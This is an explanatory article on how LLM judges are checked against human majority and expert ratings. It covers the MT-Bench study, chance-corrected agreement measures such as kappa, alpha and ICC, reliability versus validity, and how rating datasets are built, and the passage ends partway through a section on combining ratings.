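# How well LLM judges and human raters match majority and expert opinion

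## What does it mean for a judge to track a consensus?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to label, score or compare items that people could also rate. Researchers and developers use LLM judges to grade chatbot answers, summaries and computer code, and political scientists use them to classify texts. Human raters can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. The case for using a model instead rests largely on studies that find its ratings agree with human ratings. Those studies need careful reading, because "agrees with people" can mean several things and people often disagree with one another.

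The practice has two main forms. A checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates the "LLM-as-evaluator", which rates text that another model produced, from the "LLM-as-annotator", which labels text that did not come from a model. Both are LLM judges in the sense above, and researchers check them in much the same way.

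### One item and four ratings

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. A user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A (the model LLaMA-13B) lists an increase in the money supply three times in slightly different words. Assistant B (Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA further trained on conversations) describes effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

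The researchers gave both conversations to GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, and asked which assistant had answered better. GPT-4 chose B. Their standard prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model to disregard the order and length of the answers, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie.

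Suppose three people compare the same two answers, and two vote for B and one for A. These votes are invented, but Zheng and colleagues use a similar set of three in their appendix to explain how they count agreement. GPT-4 and the three people are all *raters*, meaning anyone or anything that assigns a rating. The questions and the pair of answers together are the *item*. The most frequent human vote, B, is the *majority label*. If researchers treat B as correct when they score GPT-4, B is also the *reference label*. They could instead ask an economist to compare the answers and use the economist's vote as the reference, which would make it an *expert label*.

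Researchers test a judge on hundreds or thousands of items because a single item reveals very little about it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Several people rate every item, and the researchers combine their ratings into one "gold label" per item, using a majority vote, or a mean or median for scores. They then calculate how often the judge's rating matches that label. This is called a *meta-evaluation* because it evaluates an evaluator. A judge tracks a consensus to the extent that its ratings follow the gold labels across the whole set.

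The consensus a judge tracks depends on who did the rating. Guerdan and colleagues say the rater population could be all the users in a region, a demographic group such as women over 45, or licensed radiologists. The same judge could agree well with one of these groups and poorly with another.

### Majority opinion, expert opinion and truth

Studies of LLM judges often conflate what most people say, what experts say and what is true. On easy items the three agree, so it doesn't matter which one a study uses as its target. But they can differ, as a collection of news summaries shows.

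In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers and three experts score each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One human-written summary, about a US plane over the Baltic Sea, opens with "the incident" and never explains what the incident was. The crowd workers gave it an average of 4.0 for coherence and the experts gave it 2.0. No outside fact determines how coherent three sentences are, so this is a difference between ordinary and expert opinion. A judge that matched one group's score would differ from the other's by two points.

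On another item in the collection, the experts' scores reflected the facts better than the crowd's. A guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover, and a tourist recorded the fall. According to one machine-written summary, the entire incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary 2.0 for consistency, which is meant to measure whether a summary's facts match the article, but the crowd gave it 3.4. The crowd gave only slightly more, 3.8, to an accurate summary of the same story, and less, 3.2, to a clumsy one that the experts considered fully consistent. A judge built to reproduce the crowd's scores would also have rated the inaccurate summary too highly.

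Agreeing with an expert doesn't guarantee that a rating is correct either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses the ratings that 186 physicians gave to AI answers in HealthBench, a test of how well models respond to health questions. Each physician decided whether an answer met a given criterion, and usually two physicians rated each case. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. In each of those disagreements, either at least one physician was wrong or there was no single right rating.

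Some items have a correct answer that can be checked without asking any rater and that doesn't depend on how a panel votes. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 judging two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds for x between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4, and there are 19 of them. One assistant answered 19 and the other answered 20. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked it the question separately, but as a judge it repeated the second assistant's faulty working and declared 20 correct.

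Most of the items that LLM judges rate have no known correct answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had models and people label the same political texts, and they point out that the truth is generally unobserved in such work. When a judge's rating differs from the human label, the comparison alone cannot show whether the judge is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and instructions allow more than one defensible reading.

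Raters often disagree about items that are given a "consensus" rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people had scored how well each message captured the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. A researcher can still calculate a median for the rest, but the paper calls it a "ground-truth illusion" to treat that median as a uniquely correct rating when the scores behind it conflict.

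### The MT-Bench study

The use of language models as judges took its present form in 2023. Until then, automatic scoring of text had relied mostly on measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text. These work poorly for open-ended questions, where two good answers may share few words. Several groups had begun asking language models for verdicts instead, including Zheng and colleagues, who did so in a blog post that March. In their later paper, they tried to test the approach systematically.

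MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered them, and GPT-4, other LLM judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The people, who each received $20 for judging 20 questions, cast about 3,000 votes. They could consult a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions, and could skip up to five questions if unsure. LMSYS (2023), the group that released the data, describes the votes as "expert-level" because most of the students knew the subject area of their questions. That description is fairly generous, since the votes record the preferences of educated raters rather than the professional judgement of, say, a physician or a lawyer.

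Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two different raters, picked at random, vote the same way on a randomly chosen question.

| Comparison on MT-Bench, first turn | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one person | 66% | 85% |
| One person with another person | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 with the human majority | 67% | 85% |
| One person with the human majority | 81% | 90% |
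| Random voting | 33% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The figures for the follow-up questions were nearly the same. Zheng and colleagues concluded that strong LLM judges can match human preferences and are a scalable substitute for collecting them.

The result accurately describes these votes, but it depends on leaving out ties. The researchers ran GPT-4 twice on each pair of answers, once in each order, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. Excluding ties therefore removes cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order, and it reduces the number of GPT-4–human comparisons from 1,343 to 859. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so some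 of the 85% comes from choices that few raters would get wrong.

The two rows on the human majority have attracted less attention, and in these the human raters, not GPT-4, did better. One person matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%, and the gap is 14 points with ties included. This comparison probably overstates how well the human raters did, since the paper describes no step that removes a person's own vote from the majority before comparing the two. Many of these majorities must also have consisted of one person, because GPT-4's verdicts were compared with 1,343 individual votes but only 821 majority labels, or roughly 1.6 votes per label.

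The comparison between pairs of people has the opposite fault, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Both comparisons therefore test GPT-4 somewhat differently from a human rater.

The researchers also showed people GPT-4's explanation when their votes differed from its vote, and asked whether the explanation was reasonable. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. The study cannot show whether this happened because GPT-4 had noticed something they had missed or because a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not it is right.

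The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On a sample of 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. Each conversation was judged only by the visitor who held it, so the sample contains no human majority and no measure of how often people agree with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with showing that GPT-4 matches the human consensus on Chatbot Arena better than individual people do. Zheng and colleagues made no such comparison on Chatbot Arena, and on MT-Bench individual people matched the consensus better than GPT-4 did.

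### Measuring the judge and the human in the same way

LLM judges have since become common research tools. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023. By 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human ratings. These figures cover only academic work in one field, but they fit the complaint of Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, that adoption of LLM judges has outpaced scrutiny of them.

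Most papers that skip the check implicitly rely on earlier studies, so it matters what those studies compared. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives a small example. They used language models to read the papers, and tested the models on 110 of them. On whether a paper used an LLM judge, the models' combined answer matched the human label 95% of the time, while two human annotators matched each other 89% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the models were better readers, because a third annotator had settled every dispute before the labels became final. The models were therefore compared with less noisy labels than the humans were.

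In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average scores of 16 expert raters. The benchmark for the experts was 0.158, but it was based on correlations between pairs of individual experts. Averaging 16 experts' scores removes much of the individual error that remains in a single expert's scores, so we can't tell from these two figures whether the judge was closer to expert opinion than a typical expert was. Answering that would require comparing each expert with the average of the other 15.

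He and colleagues made this kind of comparison for three sets of software-engineering ratings. In one, nine computer science students had scored the readability of 124 pieces of code. The LLM judge's agreement with the students' median was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the students was lower, at 0.23, but the human figure rose to 0.40 when He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight. The judge then no longer scored higher than the students, although with so few items the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 is not statistically significant. On all three sets, the best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall, and three much newer models were not consistently better.

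A fair test measures an LLM and a human rater in the same way and compares how close each comes to the consensus. Interpreting the result is as hard as making the comparison. A judge might come closer than most people because it makes fewer careless mistakes, or because it has absorbed the crowd's habits, including the habit of overlooking certain sentences.

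## How is agreement measured?

Researchers use several measures of how closely two raters agree, and these can give very different results for the same ratings. The right measure depends first on whether the ratings are unordered categories (such as "safe" and "unsafe"), ordered scores (such as 1 to 5), or points on a continuous scale (such as an exam mark).

### Percent agreement and chance

Percent agreement, which many papers call exact match or raw agreement, is the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. It suits categorical ratings and is easy to understand, but two raters can agree often without looking at the items.

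Suppose two raters check 1,000 answers and each passes 90% of them at random. They will both pass about 810 answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail about 10 (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on about 82%. This figure alone would make them look like careful raters, even though they chose at random.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

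Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater used the categories as often as before but assigned them without regard to the items. We calculate pₑ by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the results. For the random raters, pₑ is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

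Cohen's kappa suits two raters who both put every item into a category. For ordered scores there is a weighted version, in which large disagreements count for more than small ones. With larger or changing groups of raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, disagreement is usually 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is often the squared difference, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 1 and a 2. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing. For two raters and unordered categories, it is nearly the same as kappa.

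Many evaluations don't correct agreement for chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Papers that do report kappa often describe it with a scale from 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Caban objects that this scale has no special authority in AI evaluation. One reason to agree is that equally accurate raters can get different labels depending on the number of categories. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors reach a kappa of 0.49 ("moderate") with two equally common categories and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten. It is more useful to compare a judge's kappa with the kappa that people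 reach on the same items.

### When one category is rare

Kappa and alpha can also be low when raters agree on nearly everything. Suppose two raters check 1,000 answers for safety. They both label 960 safe and 10 unsafe, and they disagree on 30, with each rater calling 15 of these unsafe. They agree 97% of the time, but each rater labels 97.5% of answers safe, so chance alone would produce 95% agreement. Kappa and alpha are therefore both only 0.38.

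Whether 0.38 is misleading depends on what the labels are for. Of the 40 answers that at least one rater flagged as unsafe, both raters flagged only 10, so 0.38 is a better description than 97% for someone who wants to find the unsafe answers. But both raters put the share of unsafe answers at 2.5%, so they agree perfectly if the labels are only used to estimate how common such answers are.

In other cases, a low value mostly reflects a lack of variety in the items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal issues from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of how well the summaries were written. The raters gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. With only 28 issues and almost all the scores in one category, a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026),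 four raters scored how far chatbots recognised a simulated user's delusions over time. Alpha was 0.84 for one model but negative for four models that stayed at the lowest stage throughout, even though these were among the models the raters agreed on most.

Some researchers therefore replace kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). As *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) defines it, PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always 1/k, where k is the number of categories:

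PABAK = (pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

PABAK is 0.94 for the safety labels, but it is still 0.64 for the two raters who pass 90% of answers at random, and their AC1 is 0.78. *Reading Between The Lines* treats a PABAK of 0.60 to 0.69 as moderate validation if another chance-corrected measure supports it, so two raters who never read the answers could meet its standard. PABAK and AC1 avoid very low values on skewed data, but they bring back much of the problem kappa was meant to solve, which is that raters can agree by chance. It is safer to report raw agreement and kappa together, with the number of items in each combination of labels.

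Macro F1 deals with rare classes in another way. It treats one set of labels as the reference and gives the judge a separate score for each class. Precision is the share of the judge's "unsafe" labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "unsafe" labels that the judge found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes. With one of the safety raters as the reference, the other has an F1 of 0.40 on unsafe answers and 0.98 on safe ones, so macro F1 is 0.69. The poor result on the rare class pulls the average down, as it should. But macro F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the two random raters would still score 0.50.

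An average kappa can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It used kappa rather than F1 because most labels were expected to be negative. Kappa averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

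### Correlation and severity

For scores, many studies report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies Pearson's formula to the items' ranks, so it measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of the items. If there are no ties, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Pearson's r suits continuous scores, while ρ also suits ordered scores whose steps may not be equal in size.

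Both correlations ignore a constant difference in severity, because each rater's average drops out of the formula. If a person scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are 1, even though the person and the judge disagree on every score. With a pass mark of 3, the person passes three answers and the judge passes two.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can count such a difference or leave it out. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) sets out the underlying model, in which a score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater's general severity, an effect of that rater on that item, and random error. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. There are two main versions:

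ICC for absolute agreement = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(rest))

ICC for consistency = σ²(items) / (σ²(items) + σ²(rest))

Here σ² is the variance from each source, and "rest" covers the last two effects in the model. For the strict judge, the first version gives 0.77 and the second gives 1. Both versions suit continuous scores. "Consistency" here means that raters keep the items in the same relative positions, not that a judge repeats its own verdicts.

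Absolute agreement and consistency can both be reasonable measures. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) used absolute agreement to compare human graders with one another, but consistency to compare LLMs with the human consensus. The paper argues that it is easy to add the points back if a model marks every student 0.3 points too low, but hard to fix scores that put students in the wrong order. Adding points back works if somebody has measured the offset and it stays the same for new students. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, uses a safer approach and reports correlations, the average size of the judge's errors, and a separate kappa for whether each answer passes.

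In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers that three people had each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores of 36 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of these judges also passed a second test, which required a judge's average kappa with the three people to be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with one another. That standard deviation was calculated from only three pairs of people, so the exact number of passes is uncertain.

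The choice of measure doesn't always matter this much. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns with Pearson's r, kappa and alpha, but also found that none of them revealed much about why judges and people disagreed.

The table shows how the main measures treat the three invented pairs of raters. A dash marks a measure that doesn't suit the data.

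| Measure | Suited to | Two random raters who pass 90% | Safety labels with a rare class | Judge one point stricter than a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | Categories, two raters | 0 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scores, any number of raters | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Macro F1 | Categories, with a reference | 0.50 | 0.69 | – |
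| Rank correlation | Ordered or continuous scores | – | – | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Continuous scores | – | – | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency | Continuous scores | – | – | 1 |

These measures all compare one rating per rater for each item. Other measures compare the full spread of human ratings, and researchers can also compare the average scores of AI systems instead of the scores of individual answers.

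### A judge can repeat itself and still be wrong

A judge is reliable, or consistent, if it gives the same verdict each time it rates the same item, and valid if its verdicts reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues connect this distinction to two kinds of error. Random errors vary when a judge rates the same item again, so they reduce reliability. Systematic errors recur in the same kind of case, so they reduce validity but may not affect reliability.

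*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured the consistency of two small, older models and their agreement with people. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, and its scores were on average 23 points above the human scores. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 92.3%, 0.340 and 9.5 points. Current models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how well they judge, but they do show that repeating a test cannot replace a comparison with people.

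Stable verdicts can even be a sign that a judge is missing changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on pairs of texts with small edits. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit changed only the style, but 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered the quality being judged.

Agreement between different raters is better evidence than self-agreement, but its value depends on how independent their errors are. The usual coefficients come from fields where the raters are interchangeable people. One version of the ICC treats them as a random sample from a larger population. If two such people agree far more often than chance predicts, the most likely explanation is that both responded to something real in the item. People can also share prejudices, but LLM judges may have similar training data and therefore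 make the same mistakes. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if raters assigned labels independently of the items. If two judges both wrongly reject every unusual answer, kappa counts each shared mistake as agreement.

In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of translation and grammar, alpha was 0.82 among three LLM judges and 0.69 among three people. Correlations averaged 0.83 between individual judges but only about 0.65 between a judge and a person. The judges might share errors that the people don't make, or they might simply be less noisy than the people, and we can't tell which from these coefficients.

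Even when a judge is compared with a reference label, a single agreement coefficient can hide the pattern of its errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from different cultures, individual judges reached a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 with two human annotators, close to the agreement between the annotators. Yet the judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply labelled correct.

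*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured a judge's errors against verdicts that were known in advance. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions from lists of ten claims, leaving some claims out and often putting a similar but different statement in their place. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, and its kappa with the correct verdicts works out at about 0.90. But it accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones, so nearly all of its 85 errors were lenient. Five of the 130 claims accounted for 25 of the errors. Someone using this judge to decide which answers pass would let too many through, and the kappa of 0.90 would not reveal the problem.

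The same study shows why a coefficient computed without reference labels is a poor measure of the judge. KR-20 comes from educational testing, where it measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so even a perfect judge would have had a mediocre score. When Zhu ran simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Correlations and ICCs also depend on this spread, so a judge will usually score higher on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than on a set of similar ones.

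### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison of these measures in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may understate how well some of the models can judge.

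The judges compared answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively better, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows eight of the judges, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
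|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
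| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than exact match for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate between answers. Kappa is always below raw agreement unless agreement is perfect, so some drop is inevitable. The size of the drop is more surprising, and chance explains only part of it.

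The exact-match figure of 85% leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa of 0.49 includes them. If the three verdicts (A, B and tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.49 implies that judge and person agreed on about 66% of all comparisons, which is the figure Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in the original MT-Bench study when they included ties. About half of the drop from 0.85 to 0.49 therefore comes from including ties, and the other half from correcting for chance.

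A kappa of 0.49 is comparable to the agreement between two people. In the original study, two people agreed on 63% of comparisons with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511, so most were near the level of a second human rater.

The average drop was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The drop was larger on MT-Bench, probably because the other two benchmarks have no human ties to leave out. Norman and colleagues instead attribute it to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement. But when two raters use each category at the same rate, balanced labels make chance agreement as low as it can be. With two equally common labels, the drop should equal the judge's error rate, and the results come close to this. Llama 3.3 70B was wrong on 34% of JudgeBench and dropped 38 points, while Gemini 3.1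 Pro was wrong on 4% of RewardBench and dropped 6.

RewardBench also provides an extreme example of how class balance affects kappa. The standard way of loading its data puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the reference label is always A. Observed agreement then equals expected agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order.

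Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the rankings between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 20th. Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than one point on average and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench they have 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. So a judge can match human preferences about as well as its successors but be much worse at recognising the correct answer.

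To measure consistency, the researchers had 17 of the judges rate the same items three to five times. Alpha between repeated runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. They also swapped the order of the two answers to measure position bias, which is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias, 19 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. The paper calls this a "consistency–bias paradox", but it is easy to explain, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same ratings on every run.

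A judge's position bias can also look small even when swapping the answers changes many of its verdicts. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but swapping the answers changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, almost as many as for Qwen 3 8B, so the changes must have largely cancelled out. Many of them were probably random, because Minimax M2.7 was also the least repeatable of the 17 judges on that benchmark. On the harder JudgeBench items, the average share of changed verdicts rose from 10% to 17%, and for GPT-4o-mini it reached 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their verdicts.

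The researchers found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for all 21 judges) between a judge's choice and the difference in length between the answers. They tested only one prompt and don't claim that judges have stopped favouring long answers in general.

Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report a chance-corrected measure, swap the order of the answers, repeat the ratings, use at least two different kinds of benchmark, and check highly repeatable judges for position bias. These precautions are sensible, but none includes a human baseline.

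## How are datasets with both human and LLM ratings built?

To compare an LLM judge with people, researchers need items that both have rated. Some teams collect new human ratings, while others reuse ratings from older studies. Either way, their choices about raters, instructions and labels can change how good a judge looks.

### Collecting new ratings

Han and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA followed most of the usual steps to build *Judge's Verdict*, published in October 2025. They took questions from six existing benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, questions that require several facts, conversations, technical support, PDF documents and company records. Four language models answered the questions with no documents, with documents retrieved by a search system, or with the correct documents. This produced 1,994 answers, about a sixth from each benchmark. Their quality presumably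 varied widely, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

Three professionals in North America scored each answer. All had a degree, relevant subject knowledge and experience of rating similar answers. They first studied examples with agreed scores, then took part in a pilot of 350 tasks in which the organisers checked every rating. Raters had to reach 80% accuracy in the pilot before the main work began, and weekly review sessions followed.

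This training probably made the ratings more reliable, but it also made the raters more alike. Raters who understood the scale differently had to adopt the organisers' reading or risk failing the pilot. The raters' average kappa with one another, 0.801, therefore measures agreement among people trained to a shared standard, not among people in general.

Crowd studies usually use a few test questions instead of training the raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) chose its test questions by having 15 to 20 people label the same quotes and keeping the ones on which nearly everyone agreed. Such questions screen out careless workers without penalising anyone for an unusual view of a disputed item.

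For a fair comparison, people and LLM judges should also get the same instructions. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) gave their human raters the exact prompt the LLM judge received. Han and colleagues describe the human and LLM tasks in *Judge's Verdict* as identical, but the scoring differed. People gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Each LLM judge scored every answer twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The average can be 0.25 or 0.75, which people couldn't give, and the paper doesn't explain how these scores were handled in calculating kappa.

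Three ratings per item is a common choice, but it may be too few, since a 2–1 vote is weak evidence of what most people think. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets to study how best to use a fixed budget when testing which of two AI models is better. Collecting as many as 100 ratings on each of a few items could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer ratings on more items. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), also tracked who gave each rating, because most people rate several items. It too recommends more raters per item. Both papers compare AI models with each other, not LLM judges with people, so the figure of 100 doesn't directly apply to studies of LLM judges.

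Collecting LLM ratings is much cheaper than collecting human ones. Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0 so that its answers vary as little as possible. Some also run the judge several times and take the most frequent verdict. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) tested voting over ten runs on two tasks that involve assessing published research, with 100 items per task. The vote beat a single run in only 14 of 64 combinations of model, prompt and task, and the average gain was below 0.3 percentage points. Voting removes random errors, so it helps little when a model repeats its mistakes. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers in all ten runs and was right 31% of the time.

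### Combining the human ratings

The researchers now have several human ratings for each item and usually want one reference label. In this invented example, five people score four answers as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right).

| Answer | Ratings by A, B, C, D, E | Majority vote | Median | Strict consensus | Senior rater | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
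| 2 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | No label | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 0, 0, 1 | Tie (0 or 2) | 1 | No label | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | No label | 0 | 1 |

**Majority vote** works well when most raters are right and make different mistakes. If three people answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But on a hard item where each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Researchers also need a rule for ties. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from eleven LLMs, picks the tied label that comes first alphabetically. That rule would give answer 3 a score of 0, even though as many people gave it full marks as gave it 0.

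The **median** uses the order of the scores, so it suits scales better than unordered categories. It gives answer 3 a score of 1, which only one person chose. This is a reasonable compromise if the answer is of middling quality, but it is misleading if the question has two readings and the answer is right under only one of them.

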